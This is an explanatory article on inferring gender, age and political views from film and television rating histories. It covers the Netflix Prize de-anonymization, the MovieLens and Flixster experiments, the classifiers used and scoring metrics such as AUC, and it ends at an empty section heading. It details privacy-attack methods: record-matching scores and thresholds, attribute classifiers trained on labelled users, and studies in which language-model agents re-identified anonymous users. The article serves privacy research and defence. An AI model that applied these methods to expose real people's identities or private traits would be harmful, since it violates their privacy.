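# Inferring gender, age and political views from film and television rating histories

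## Rating histories and what an attacker can do with them

Users of film and television services often rate what they watch, usually with one to five stars, and the services use those ratings to recommend other titles. The ratings also correlate with facts the users never entered, such as their gender, approximate age and which party they support. Computer scientists have measured how well someone with the ratings can predict these facts, and have designed ways to make the prediction harder.

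A rating history is the list of titles that one person has rated, with the stars for each. Stack the histories of all users and the result is the user-item matrix, a table with one row per user and one column per title. Here is an invented one with four users and five films:

| | Braveheart | The Color Purple | Dumb and Dumber | Fahrenheit 9/11 | The Princess Diaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | | 5 | | 4 | 4 |
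| Ben | 5 | | 4 | | |
| Carla | 3 | | | 5 | |
| Dev | 4 | | | 1 | |

Eleven of the twenty cells are empty. Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues point out in *You Might Also Like* that real matrices are far emptier, because a catalogue has many more titles than one person can watch and judge. The best-known example is the dataset that Netflix released in 2006 for a public contest, the Netflix Prize. It has about 100 million ratings by some 480,000 subscribers, and the online notes *2006 Netflix Prize* put the catalogue at nearly 18,000 titles. That makes about 8.6 billion cells, of which roughly 1.2% hold a rating. An empty cell usually means that the person has never seen the film, not that they gave it a low rating. Knowing which films a person rated therefore provides information beyond the ratings themselves.

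### Attribute inference, re-identification and membership inference

Attribute inference means predicting a private attribute, one the user has not disclosed, from other data about that person. Here the data are a rating history, and the attribute is gender, age group or party affiliation. If a user named Dev gives one star to *Fahrenheit 9/11*, Michael Moore's attack on the Bush administration, an attacker might guess that Dev votes Republican. The guess may be wrong, and the attacker can make it without knowing who Dev is. The glossary entry *attribute inference attacks* from NIST, the US standards institute, defines the term more narrowly, as an attack in which the attacker knows part of a record used to train a model and works out a sensitive attribute of that record. In the studies of film ratings, the target is more often a new user whose data was not used in training.

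Re-identification means finding out which named person an anonymous record belongs to. The attacker wants to know who Dev is and may not care how Dev votes.

In membership inference, an attacker tries to learn whether particular data was used to train a model. *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender Systems*, a survey by He, Chen and colleagues (2025), describes attacks that test for a user's whole history and attacks that test for a single interaction, such as Dev's rating of *Braveheart*. A successful attack of the first kind may show only that Dev was a customer, while one of the second kind can show what Dev watched. A difficulty specific to recommender systems is that two people with similar tastes may receive similar suggestions even if the service trained its model on only one of them.

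### The Netflix Prize records

Re-identification came to wide notice through the Netflix data. Netflix, then a DVD rental company, offered a million dollars for a better recommendation algorithm and gave contestants dated ratings from about an eighth of its subscribers, with names and other identifying details removed. Its contest page assured readers that even people who knew all their own ratings and dates probably could not find themselves reliably, since the release was a small sample and Netflix had altered some of the data. (Subscribers later sued.)

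Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) tested that assurance in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*. Their attacker knows a few films that the target has rated, with approximate stars and dates. A program scores every record in the release against this fragment. Each film that appears in both raises the score, and raises it more when the stars and dates are closer. Rarely rated films also count more. Each film's weight is one divided by the logarithm of the number of subscribers who rated it, so a film with 100 raters counts two and a half times as much as one with 100,000. The program accepts the best-scoring record only if its score exceeds the second-best by more than 1.5 standard deviations of all the scores. Otherwise it returns no match, which is the correct result for most Netflix subscribers because they were not in the release. When Narayanan and Shmatikov deleted the target's record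 and ran the program again, it correctly returned no match with high probability.

An attacker who knew eight of a subscriber's ratings, of which two could be completely wrong, and their dates to within 14 days could single out 99% of the records. Two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough for 68%, and for the other 32% the attacker needed only about three more bits of information, equivalent to choosing among eight equally likely candidates. Without dates, two films were not enough, but an attacker who knew six out of eight films outside the 500 most rated could still single out 84% of subscribers. To check the alterations, Narayanan and Shmatikov obtained the real histories of two acquaintances and found at most 1 of 306 ratings changed in one record and 5 of 229 in the other.

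In those tests the fragments came from the Netflix records themselves. To try the attack with outside knowledge, Narayanan and Shmatikov used the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), where people post ratings publicly, often under their own names. The site's terms restrict automated collection, so they used only a few dozen users. Two of them strongly matched a Netflix record. The best candidate led the next by 28 standard deviations in one case and 15 in the other, while for nearly everyone else the lead was no more than 2. Narayanan and Shmatikov could not confirm the two matches with certainty, and they present the exercise as a proof of concept that does not show what share of IMDb users an attacker could find.

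They then read the full Netflix history of one of the two. They said they could tell the person's political orientation "immediately" from strong opinions on *Power and Terror: Noam Chomsky in Our Times* and *Fahrenheit 9/11*, and could make "strong guesses" about religious views from ratings of *Jesus of Nazareth* and *The Gospel of John*. The person had also given one star to both titles with mainly gay themes. None of this was visible in the person's public IMDb ratings.

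The evidence for the link is much stronger than the evidence for the inferences about the person's politics and religion. The link is based on a measured margin between the matched record and every other record in the release. Two researchers guessed the person's politics and religion from film titles, and they report no check of either guess against the person's actual views. Research on attribute inference instead uses a statistical classifier and measures how often it is right.

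In their retrospective *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019) explain that a few facts about a person can together identify them, even if none of the facts is unique. They trace this general principle back some 60 years. They also list inferring sensitive facts from innocuous data as a separate risk from the loss of anonymity.

Language models have since made re-identification easier to carry out. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, re-ran the Netflix attack on pools of 1,000 subscribers, using plain-language instructions instead of a purpose-built algorithm. They gave the attacker two ratings, each with a 50% chance of being one star off, and dates that were wrong by up to three weeks. Agents running OpenAI's GPT-5 found the right record in 79.2% of cases, compared with 56.0% for the 2008 method, or 60.2% when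 that method used a looser tolerance for dates. Agents running Anthropic's Claude 4.5 found it in 53.3%, so the gain depended on the model. With eight ratings, all the methods came close to 100%. Finding a record in a pool of 1,000 is much easier than finding it in the full release.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) used Reddit posts about films instead of star ratings. They split each person's posts into two profiles by forum and had language models match the profiles among 9,781 candidates. At a setting where nine out of ten proposed matches were right, the models found 3.1% of the users who had mentioned one film in both profiles and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Longer histories were therefore much easier to match, even when the ratings had to come from ordinary conversation.

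European regulators treat identification and inference as separate dangers. The European Data Protection Board's consultation draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), sets three tests for whether data are anonymous. As the law firm William Fry summarises them, data pass the isolation test if no record is unique, and the linkage test if nobody can tie a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to the same person's record elsewhere. They pass the inference test if nobody can draw a conclusion that is both specific and meaningful. Data that fail a test need further analysis but are not automatically personal. The Netflix records would fail the isolation test, because for most subscribers no other record in the release was a close match, even when Narayanan and Shmatikov compared only the titles rated. But if a thousand people had identical records and 950 of them voted the same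 way, an attacker could guess each person's vote with good odds even though no record singled anyone out.

### Where the attacker stands

How much an attacker can do depends on what it sees, and the service that holds the ratings sees the most. *Recommending with an Agenda* (Bhagat, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2013) considers a recommender that provides a genuine service while trying to learn an attribute that some users have withheld. This attacker does not need to re-identify users, because it already has their accounts. It can also choose which titles a new user sees and rates, under the pretext of improving the recommendations.

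An outsider with a released dataset, as in the Netflix case, sees complete rows without names. The attacker needs outside knowledge of a person to re-identify them, though a conversation about films with a colleague may reveal enough to find that colleague's row. The attacker can infer attributes without knowing anything else about the individual, and can do so for every row at once.

Other outsiders never see a rating. Calandrino and colleagues study an attacker who watches public lists such as "customers who bought this item also bought" and already knows some of the target's transactions. When a title rises at the same time in the lists of several items the target is known to have, the attacker concludes that the target has probably just added it. They stress that this differs from re-identification, which assumes direct access to the records. In more recent work, the outsider has a particular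 person's own recommendations. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists*, consider attackers ranging from a curious fellow user who has obtained someone's list to a developer inside the company. *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2026) likewise uses an attack model that works from the recommended films, without access to the history behind them.

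Nearly all of these attribute attacks assume that some users have disclosed the attribute. A classifier learns what distinguishes the groups from these users' ratings and answers. Bhagat and colleagues describe them as users who are not privacy-sensitive, and Zhang and Liu call them "contributors"; the plain term is labelled users. Withholding the attribute therefore protects a person less than one might expect, since the classifier learns the pattern from other people's disclosures. The evidence is also limited, because researchers can check a guess only where they know the true answer. The people on whom they test a classifier have therefore usually disclosed the attribute as well, and those who withhold it may rate differently.

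### Matrix factorization and the attribute bias

Several of the attacks, and one of the main defences, build on the method by which many services predict ratings. Matrix factorization gives each user and each title a short list of numbers, called a vector. To predict a rating, multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the products. Carla has not rated *The Color Purple*. Suppose her vector is (1.5, 0.5) and the film's is (2.0, 1.0). The prediction is then

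1.5 × 2.0 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 3.5 stars.

One can think of each position in the vector as a quality that a film has, and a user likes, to some degree. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, illustrate this with two axes, one from films for women to films for men and the other from serious to escapist. Real systems use perhaps 20 to 100 numbers per vector, and nobody decides in advance what they stand for. A program adjusts all the vectors to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual ratings, counting only the cells that contain ratings. A penalty on large numbers in the vectors keeps the program from fitting chance patterns in the data.

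A gendered axis similar to the one in that illustration also appeared in real data. When Koren and colleagues factorized the Netflix matrix using only the ratings, the most important dimension had lowbrow comedies and horror films for a male or adolescent audience at one end, and serious drama and comedy with strong female leads at the other. The labels are their interpretation of where the films fell, and they did not compare them with the sex of the subscribers.

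Practical systems add corrections for generous users and popular films. In an example from Koren and colleagues the average rating is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* does 0.5 better than average, and a critical user named Joe rates 0.3 below it, so the estimate before any account of Joe's tastes is 3.9. The attribute bias is a correction of the same kind for a whole group of users. In the version of Ioannidis, Montanari and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy Tradeoffs in Predictive Analytics*, the formula becomes

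rating = user vector · title vector + x × b + noise,

where x is +1 for members of one group and −1 for members of the other, and b is the title's attribute bias. Let x be +1 for women, and suppose that women give *The Color Purple* 4.1 stars on average and men 3.5. The bias is half the difference, 0.3. The prediction for Carla rises from 3.5 to 3.8, and for a man with exactly her vector it falls to 3.2. The rule that b equals half the gap between the group averages holds only if the rest of the user's vector is independent of the attribute. If women and men also differ in their vectors, part of the gap lies there.

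The service estimates b for every title using labelled users, whose x is known. It can then infer x for a new user who has rated titles but not given her gender. It finds the vector that best explains her ratings if x is +1, does the same for −1, and keeps whichever value leaves the smaller total error. A single rating is weak evidence because the noise in one person's stars easily exceeds 0.3, but the small differences add up over many titles with a sizeable b. A title whose b is close to zero provides almost no direct evidence about x, though it still helps to estimate the vector.

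## The film datasets and how inference is scored

Most of the evidence on inferring gender and age from film ratings comes from two datasets, MovieLens 1M and a sample from the site Flixster. Evidence on party affiliation comes from a television survey, Politics-and-TV.

### MovieLens 1M

The usual test set is the *MovieLens 1M Dataset* (2003) from GroupLens, a research group at the University of Minnesota that runs the film recommendation site MovieLens. It has 1,000,209 ratings, in whole stars from one to five, by 6,040 people who joined the site in 2000. According to RecSysWiki's *MovieLens 1M Details*, the ratings date from April 2000 to February 2003 and cover 3,706 films. About 95.5% of the possible user-film pairs have no rating.

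Users could enter their gender (male or female), an age bracket, one of 21 occupations and a zip code. GroupLens warns that users gave this information voluntarily and that nobody checked it. If a woman registered as a man, a classifier that correctly identifies her as a woman is marked wrong. GroupLens included only people who had provided some demographic information and rated at least 20 films. In *BlurM(or)e*, Strucks, Slokom and Larson (2019) count 4,331 men, who gave about 750,000 of the ratings, and 1,709 women, who gave about 250,000. Men rated about 173 films on average and women about 146, so the number of films a person rated is itself a weak clue to gender.

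The data are old, but the newer MovieLens releases are of no use for this purpose. GroupLens left demographic information out of both its release of 10 million ratings and the set of 32 million ratings it compiled in October 2023.

Researchers often reduce age to two groups. Bhagat and colleagues describe theirs as young adults aged 18 to 35 and adults aged 36 to 65. The dataset cannot be split exactly this way because it records age in brackets: under 18, 18–24, 25–34, 35–44, 45–49, 50–55, and 56 or over. The closest possible split is between 34 and 35, and people over 65 cannot be removed without also removing those aged 56 to 65. Bhagat and colleagues report a ratio of 1 to 1.3 between the two groups.

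The number of age groups has a large effect on the score. Shafiloo, Kaedi and Pourmiri (2021), in *Predicting user demographics based on interest analysis*, trained classifiers on summaries of the films each MovieLens user rated. Their best classifier chose the correct age bracket out of seven for 41% of users. With three broader groups, the figure rose to 65% on the same rating histories because the task was easier.

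### The Flixster sample

Flixster is another film-rating site. The sample that Bhagat and colleagues used has about 26,000 users, 9,921 films and 5.6 million ratings, or about 215 ratings per user compared with 166 on MovieLens. Gender is the only attribute they study in this sample, and they do not explain how Flixster obtained it. Women outnumber men 1.7 to 1 but gave only 1.5 times as many ratings, so here too men rated slightly more films each.

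Bhagat and colleagues removed Flixster users with fewer than 20 ratings, and removed films with fewer than 20 raters from both datasets. Every MovieLens user already had at least 20 ratings, so filtering that dataset only reduced the number of films, to about 3,000. Ioannidis and colleagues used the same filters. The results therefore provide little evidence about people who have rated only five or ten films, who are presumably harder to classify.

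The Flixster sample also differs from the site as a whole. *Protecting Implicit Sensitive Information from Inference Attacks*, a master's thesis by Strucks (2019), reports that the full dataset has about a million users, who average 16 ratings each, and that 53% of them are men. The sample is 63% women, so a classifier tuned to it would start by overestimating the share of women among Flixster users in general.

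### Ten-fold cross-validation

Testing a classifier on the same users it learned from would overstate its accuracy. Logistic regression, one of the standard methods, learns a weight for each film, multiplies it by the user's star rating (zero if the film is unrated) and adds up the results. With 3,706 weights and only 6,040 users, it can easily fit coincidences, such as an obscure film that three women and no men happened to rate. Such a pattern would help it classify those three women but no other users.

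Ten-fold cross-validation avoids this problem. Ioannidis and colleagues randomly divide the users into ten equal parts, or folds. For MovieLens, each fold has 604 people. They train the classifier on nine folds, which represent labelled users, and test it on the tenth, which represents users who withheld the attribute. They repeat this until each fold has been the test set once, then average the ten scores. Each user is therefore tested once, by a classifier trained without that user's ratings or gender.

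The ten scores also vary with how the users are divided. In Strucks's experiments with logistic regression on MovieLens, the AUC (a score explained below) averaged 0.81 with a standard deviation of 0.02 across folds. The average varies less than a single fold's score, but a difference of one point between two studies that divided the users differently is still weak evidence that one method is better.

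Cross-validation trains and tests a classifier on users from the same source, so it does not test whether the classifier works on users from a different one. Slokom, Hanjalic and Larson (2021), in *Towards user-oriented privacy for recommender system data*, point out that this makes the attack somewhat stronger than a real one, since a real attacker may have no training data from the same source as the targets. That applies to an outsider who has obtained a dataset without labels, but the test is realistic for the recommendation service itself, which has labelled users from the same source.

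### Accuracy and the base rate

Accuracy is the share of users the classifier labels correctly, and it should be compared with the base rate, the share of users in the largest group. Of the 6,040 MovieLens users, 4,331 are men, so answering "male" every time, without looking at any ratings, gives 71.7% accuracy. A classifier with 80% accuracy would be right about 4,832 users, which is 501 more, or a gain of about eight percentage points. It would make 1,208 errors instead of 1,709, a reduction of 29%.

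The same 80% accuracy would be more impressive for gender in the Flixster sample, where the base rate is 63%, or for the two MovieLens age groups, where it is about 57%. The gains would be 17 and about 23 points, respectively.

Accuracy also hides which users the classifier gets wrong. Here are two invented classifiers, both with 80% accuracy on MovieLens, next to the constant answer "male":

| | Always "male" | Even classifier | Lopsided classifier |
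|---|---|---|---|
| Men labelled correctly | 4,331 (100%) | 3,465 (80%) | 4,114 (95%) |
| Women labelled correctly | 0 (0%) | 1,367 (80%) | 718 (42%) |
| Accuracy | 71.7% | 80% | 80% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 80% | 68.5% |
| Precision of "male" | 71.7% | 91% | 81% |
| Precision of "female" | none given | 61% | 77% |

The first two rows show the recall for each group, which is the percentage of men (or women) the classifier labels correctly. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two recalls. It gives both groups equal weight whatever their size, so the constant answer scores 50%, the same as a coin toss. By this measure, the even classifier is clearly better.

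Precision is the share of users labelled female who are women. The even classifier labels 1,367 women and 866 men as female, so its precision is 61%. The lopsided one finds far fewer women, but its precision is 77%. An attacker who wants to find as many women as possible would choose the even classifier, while one who wants a short list with few mistakes would choose the lopsided one.

Published precision and recall figures can be hard to interpret because authors do not always say which group the figures describe. In experiments by Strucks and colleagues, logistic regression reached a precision of 0.84, a recall of 0.83 and an accuracy of 0.76 on MovieLens. These figures are consistent with one another if precision and recall are for men. In that case, the classifier correctly identified about 3,595 men, misclassified about 685 women as men, and correctly identified only 60% of the women.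 Its balanced accuracy was about 71%, and its accuracy was four percentage points above the base rate.

Strucks and colleagues compare these results with those of the earlier *BlurMe* (Weinsberg, Bhagat and Ioannidis, 2012), for which they list a precision and a recall of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.802. The precision and recall cannot be for men alone, because the accuracy would then be only 71%. They are probably averages over men and women, weighted by group size, which is how Shafiloo and colleagues calculate precision. Recall averaged this way always equals accuracy, so it has the same base-rate problem and adds no information.

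### Precision and the size of the groups

Precision depends on the population as well as the classifier. The even classifier answers "female" for 80% of women and 20% of men, so a woman is four times as likely as a man to get that answer. To find the odds that a "female" answer is right, multiply this 4 by the ratio of women to men among the users:

odds of being right = (recall for women ÷ share of men mislabelled) × (women ÷ men).

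MovieLens has 0.39 women for every man, so the odds that a "female" prediction is correct are about 1.6 to 1, which is the 61% precision in the table. In the Flixster sample, with 1.7 women per man, the odds would be 6.8 to 1 and the precision 87%. On a service with one woman for every nine men, the odds would be 4 to 9, and more than two thirds of the "female" predictions would be wrong. The recalls and the balanced accuracy are the same in all three cases. An attacker who moves a classifier from one service to another therefore cannot assume that its predictions will be equally reliable, even if men and women rate films the same way on both.

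### AUC

Most classifiers give each user a score, such as an estimated probability of being male, and users who score above a chosen cut-off are labelled "male". Accuracy, precision and recall all change with the cut-off. AUC (area under the curve) needs no cut-off because it is the chance that a randomly chosen man gets a higher score than a randomly chosen woman.

Suppose a classifier gives three men scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two women scores of 0.6 and 0.2. The man has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one man and one woman, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The exception is the man with 0.4 and the woman with 0.6. MovieLens has about 7.4 million such pairs. A classifier that gives everyone the same score has an AUC of 0.5, because every pair is a tie and a tie counts as half. Ioannidis and colleagues treat 0.5 as perfect privacy and 1 as no privacy.

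AUC compares one man with one woman at a time, so the size of each group doesn't affect it as long as the distribution of scores within each group stays the same. If MovieLens had twice as many men, always answering "male" would be 83.5% accurate instead of 71.7%, but its AUC would still be 0.5. Strucks and colleagues therefore recommend AUC and say that researchers should not use accuracy on unbalanced data at all. They criticize Weinsberg and colleagues for reporting AUC when inferring gender but accuracy when testing a defence.

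One of Strucks's experiments shows how badly the other measures can mislead. He trained logistic regression on a single random rating from each MovieLens user. The precision was 0.74 and the recall 0.89, which suggest a good classifier, but the AUC was 0.54, barely better than guessing. If the precision and recall are again for men, the classifier labelled 89% of the men and about 79% of the women as male. Its accuracy was then about 70%, slightly worse than labelling everyone male.

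AUC does not show how sure an attacker can be about any one person. For example, on a service with equal numbers of men and women, one attacker might know the gender of 40% of users for certain and have no idea about the rest. This attacker ranks a man and a woman in the wrong order only if both are in the unknown 60% and a coin toss goes against it, which happens in 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 18% of pairs, so its AUC is 0.82. A second attacker that has an 82% chance of being right about each user also has an AUC of 0.82, but it cannot be certain about anyone. Mutual information, which measures leakage in bits, is also an average over users and does not show how exposed any one of them is.

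Ioannidis and colleagues plot the odds that a real classifier gives for each MovieLens user being male, on a logarithmic scale. They divide the probability of "male" from logistic regression by the probability of "female" and take the logarithm of the result. Zero means that the two are equally probable. If the logarithm is natural, 2.3 means odds of ten to one for "male" and −2.3 means the same odds for "female". With an AUC of 0.82, the men and the women formed two clearly separated groups on this scale, but some women scored higher than some men. The odds are the classifier's own estimates, so an attacker can rely on them only if about ten in eleven of the users given odds of ten to one for "male" are men.

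## Inferring gender and age from a complete film rating history

An attacker with complete rating histories can use standard classifiers from an introductory machine learning course. Weinsberg and colleagues showed in 2012 that a recommender can infer gender from ratings alone if a relatively small number of users have disclosed theirs. They also proposed a defence that adds misleading ratings to a history. Later researchers mostly kept their attack design and changed the classifier, the dataset or the attribute inferred.

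### From ratings to a guess

The attacker starts with the user-item matrix and puts a zero in every empty cell. On MovieLens 1M, each user's row then has 3,706 numbers, most of them zeros. A training program takes the rows and genders of the labelled users and produces a rule, which the attacker applies to everyone else's rows. The rule treats each film as a column of numbers, regardless of what the film is about. The column for *The Color Purple*, for example, may be filled in more often for women than for men.

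Using zero for unrated films is convenient but a little odd, because it puts a film the user has never seen just below one the user hated. This matters for judging how much the star ratings contribute.

In the version that Strucks and colleagues reconstructed, the attacker tries two forms of naive Bayes, then logistic regression and a support vector machine. Naive Bayes is the easiest to work by hand. Its Bernoulli form first replaces every rating with a 1, so that it uses only whether a user rated a film. It then compares how common each entry is among labelled women and labelled men. Suppose an attacker has 700 labelled men and 300 labelled women, there are only three films, and a new user has rated two of them (all the numbers are invented):

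| | Women who rated it | Men who rated it | New user | Women ÷ men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braveheart | 30% | 40% | rated | 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75 |
| The Color Purple | 20% | 5% | rated | 0.20 ÷ 0.05 = 4 |
| Dumb and Dumber | 10% | 20% | not rated | 0.90 ÷ 0.80 = 1.125 |

For the unrated film, the last column compares the shares of women and men who did not rate it. Multiplying the three ratios gives 3.375, so a woman is about 3.4 times as likely as a man to have this history. Because there are fewer women than men, the attacker multiplies by 300 ÷ 700 and gets odds of about 1.45 to 1, or a 59% probability that the user is a woman. With equal numbers of women and men, the probability would be 77%.

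If the user had not rated *The Color Purple*, the film's ratio would have been 0.80 ÷ 0.95, or 0.84, and the probability would have dropped to 23%. Having rated the film multiplies the odds by four, while not having rated it lowers them by only 16%. One missing rating is therefore weak evidence here, but a real history has thousands of them.

Naive Bayes is called "naive" because it treats the films as unrelated among users of the same gender. But a woman who rated *Sense and Sensibility* is probably more likely than other women to have rated *Persuasion*, another Jane Austen adaptation. Naive Bayes counts the two films as independent evidence of her gender, although the second adds little to the first. Its probabilities therefore tend to be too close to 0 or 1, even when it ranks users fairly well.

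The multinomial form of naive Bayes keeps the star ratings and counts each star as a separate vote for the film. It calculates the share of all women's stars that went to each film, and the same share for men. For every star a user gave a film, it multiplies the odds that the user is female by the ratio of the women's share to the men's. If *The Color Purple* received 0.2% of the women's stars and 0.1% of the men's, the ratio is 2. A five-star rating then multiplies the odds by 2⁵, or 32, and even a one-star rating from someone who hated the film doubles them.

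Logistic regression gives each film a weight, as described earlier, and turns the total into a probability. Let positive weights point to "female", and suppose that *The Color Purple* has a weight of 0.4 and *Braveheart* −0.1, with a starting value of −0.9 because women are the minority. A user who gave both films four stars gets

−0.9 + 4 × 0.4 − 4 × 0.1 = 0.3,

and 1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.3) is a 57% probability of "female". Training looks for the weights that make the true genders of the labelled users as probable as possible, with a penalty on large weights. Because it adjusts all the weights together, two films with the same audience share the credit and do not count twice.

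A linear support vector machine also has one weight per film. Training finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the men and the women, while allowing some users to fall on the wrong side. AUC can be calculated using each user's distance from the boundary as the score.

### Scores on MovieLens and Flixster

The table below shows the AUCs for inferring gender from MovieLens ratings that Weinsberg and colleagues reported in 2012 and those that Strucks and colleagues obtained in 2019 when they repeated the experiment. Both teams used ten-fold cross-validation.

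| Classifier | Original, 2012 | Reproduction, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, Bernoulli | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Naive Bayes, multinomial | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Support vector machine | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Logistic regression | 0.85 | 0.81 |

In the original experiment, logistic regression's accuracy was 8.5 percentage points above the base rate. The reproduction's AUC was consistently three to seven points lower than the original's. Strucks and colleagues did not have the original code, the 2012 paper did not give every setting, and they had to divide the users into folds themselves.

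They also found that simply dividing all ratings by five, so that the stars ran from 0 to 1, raised the accuracy of logistic regression from 76% to 81%. They did not investigate why, but the penalty on large weights probably explains it. If the inputs are a fifth as large, the weights must be five times as large to have the same effect. The usual penalty is on the square of each weight, so it becomes 25 times as large, which makes the classifier less likely to fit coincidences.

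If this is right, the reproduction's lower scores are due more to a default setting than to the data. A more recent experiment is consistent with this explanation. Roy, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look on Gender Stereotypes in Movie Recommender Systems*, scaled every user's row to the same length and chose the classifier's settings by a systematic search. Using only the MovieLens ratings, they got an AUC of 0.86 and an accuracy of 80% with both logistic regression and a support vector machine, which agrees with the 2012 results.

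They also gave more weight to mistakes about women in training, to compensate for the smaller number of women. Their logistic regression had a precision of 0.61 and a recall of 0.75. These figures fit the reported accuracy only if they describe women. In that case, the classifier correctly labelled 75% of the women and about 81% of the men, for a balanced accuracy of about 78%, compared with about 71% in the 2019 reproduction. So the attack finds most of the women, and its accuracy does not come mainly from labelling users as men.

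Bhagat and colleagues extended the comparison to age and to the Flixster sample. These are their AUCs when the classifiers could use every rating a user had given:

| Classifier | Gender, MovieLens | Age, MovieLens | Gender, Flixster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.865 | 0.906 | 0.861 |
| Support vector machine with a curved boundary | 0.838 | 0.893 | not given |
| Naive Bayes, multinomial | 0.810 | 0.817 | 0.747 |
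| Matrix factorization with attribute biases | 0.827 | 0.825 | 0.650 |

They designed the classifier in the last row for users with few ratings, so it should not do best on full histories. Logistic regression did best in every column. It did almost as well on Flixster as on MovieLens, although the Flixster sample has a different catalogue and a majority of women, so the result is not specific to MovieLens. The same four people wrote this paper and the 2012 one, so the agreement with Roy and colleagues on MovieLens is more valuable as independent confirmation. Nobody outside the original team has comparably checked the results for the Flixster sample.

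Age was easier to infer than gender, but the classifier only had to predict whether a user was younger or older than the mid-thirties. These two groups may be easy to separate because many of their members are decades apart in age. The AUC does not show how well the classifier would distinguish a 33-year-old from a 37-year-old.

### How much data the attacker needs

To find out how many ratings the attack needs, Strucks kept a random selection of each MovieLens user's ratings, up to a fixed maximum, and discarded the rest. With a single rating, logistic regression was barely better than guessing. It improved as follows:

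| Maximum ratings per user | 5 | 20 | 100 | 200 | no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC for gender | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

He concludes that a gender classifier needs no more than 200 ratings per user. The AUC does level off, but partly because a limit of 200 leaves most histories intact. About half of MovieLens users rated fewer than 100 films, according to Bhagat and colleagues. The table shows that an attacker loses little by ignoring the excess ratings of the most active users, but it is weaker evidence that a user's 300th rating reveals nothing.

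The limit also applied to the labelled users. A real service could train on its labelled users' full histories and then classify a newcomer who has rated 20 films, and the resulting AUC might be higher or lower than 0.69. A newcomer's first 20 ratings are also not a random sample. Shafiloo and colleagues found that about half of the earliest ratings on MovieLens go to the most popular 5% of films, and that this share falls as users continue. When they used only those 202 films, which account for 30% of all ratings, their best accuracy for gender fell from 80% to 75%, a loss of more than half of the attack's advantage over the base rate.

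There is less evidence about how many labelled users the attacker needs. *Cognitive Inference of Demographic Data by User Ratings* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2017) varied this number using data from Douban, a Chinese film-rating site. The data contained 243,000 ratings of 2,300 films by 1,452 users who had stated their gender and age. Predictions of both improved as a larger share of the users was included in training, but each increase helped less than the one before. Even training on 90% of the users meant having only about 1,300 labelled people. A large service could have far more, so only a small percentage of its users would need to disclose their gender for the attack to work on the rest.

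More complex models have added little. Strucks and colleagues cite a deep neural network, published by Liu, Qu and colleagues in 2019, that reached 82% accuracy for gender. This is about two points more than the logistic regression of 2012, a small difference given that accuracy in the reproduction varied by about as much between folds. Other methods that can detect combinations of films did worse than the simple weights of logistic regression. In a test by Roy and colleagues on a single split of MovieLens, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.877, while XGBoost and AdaBoost, which combine many small decision rules, had 0.823 and 0.782. The support vector machine with a curved boundary also did worse than logistic regression in both comparisons that Bhagat and colleagues report for MovieLens.

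This pattern suggests that most of the usable information comes from many films that each shift the odds a little, and that combinations of films add little more. It may also reflect the size of the dataset, because complex models usually need more than 6,000 users to outperform simpler ones. Some errors are unavoidable because some men have histories much like those of typical women, and some users may have entered the wrong gender.

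### Titles rated and stars given

A rating history could reveal gender because women and men may rate different films, or may rate the same films differently. If the titles alone are enough, a service that records only what people watch can also infer gender, and users cannot prevent this by changing the star ratings they give.

The titles a person has rated reveal a great deal even without the stars. The Bernoulli classifier, which ignores the stars, had an AUC of 0.81 in the original experiment and 0.77 in the reproduction. The multinomial classifier, which uses them, scored three or four points higher. That gap can't be attributed to the stars alone, because the two classifiers also differ in how they calculate probabilities and treat unrated films.

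Strucks made a better comparison by keeping the classifier the same. He trained logistic regression on a matrix of ones and zeros and got an AUC of 0.81, the same as with the star ratings. He concludes that the exact ratings "seem to be irrelevant", and says that Weinsberg and colleagues had observed the same effect.

This may understate what the stars can reveal, because replacing them with ones also makes the inputs smaller, as did the division by five that raised accuracy from 76% to 81%. If the stars were on their original scale, as they seem to have been, the matrix of ones may have lost accuracy by discarding them and gained about as much from an effectively heavier penalty. A fair test would compare the matrix of ones with stars on a scale from 0 to 1.

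The other reason is that unrated films are entered as zero. Suppose as many women as men rate *Dumb and Dumber*, but women usually give it two stars and men four. Logistic regression gives the film a single weight, which would have to be negative for "female" so that four stars count more strongly toward "male" than two. But then a woman's two stars also count toward "male", compared with not having rated the film. The classifier can correct for this only indirectly, through its starting value and the other films. The format therefore works well for detecting who has rated a film but poorly for detecting who liked it.

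The factorization method of Bhagat and colleagues compares a user's stars with the ratings predicted for each gender on the same films, and does not directly use the user's choice of films. On MovieLens it still reached an AUC of 0.827 for gender and 0.825 for age, so the stars there must be quite informative. On Flixster its AUC was only 0.650, while logistic regression, which also uses the choice of titles, reached 0.861. The choice of titles seems to matter much more there, but the two classifiers differ in other ways too, so the gap only roughly indicates how much it adds.

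Xu and colleagues likewise found that star ratings helped. Their model represents each film as a list of learned numbers, and each user as the sum of those lists, each multiplied by the user's rating. On the Douban data, it scored 21.2% higher, in relative terms, than the best competing method, which ignored ratings, on a measure that combines precision and recall for gender and age together. They did not test their model without the ratings, so some of the improvement may have come from other differences between the methods. They also rescaled the ratings so that the lowest possible one became zero, which removed films with that rating from the sum.

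The titles a user has rated and the star ratings they gave both carry information about gender, and much of it overlaps. A user who loves costume dramas will rate more of them and rate them higher, so an attacker who already knows the titles learns less from the star ratings. The titles alone are enough for most of the accuracy achieved so far on MovieLens. Experiments that withhold one source at a time could measure how much the other reveals on its own.

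### Which films carry the information

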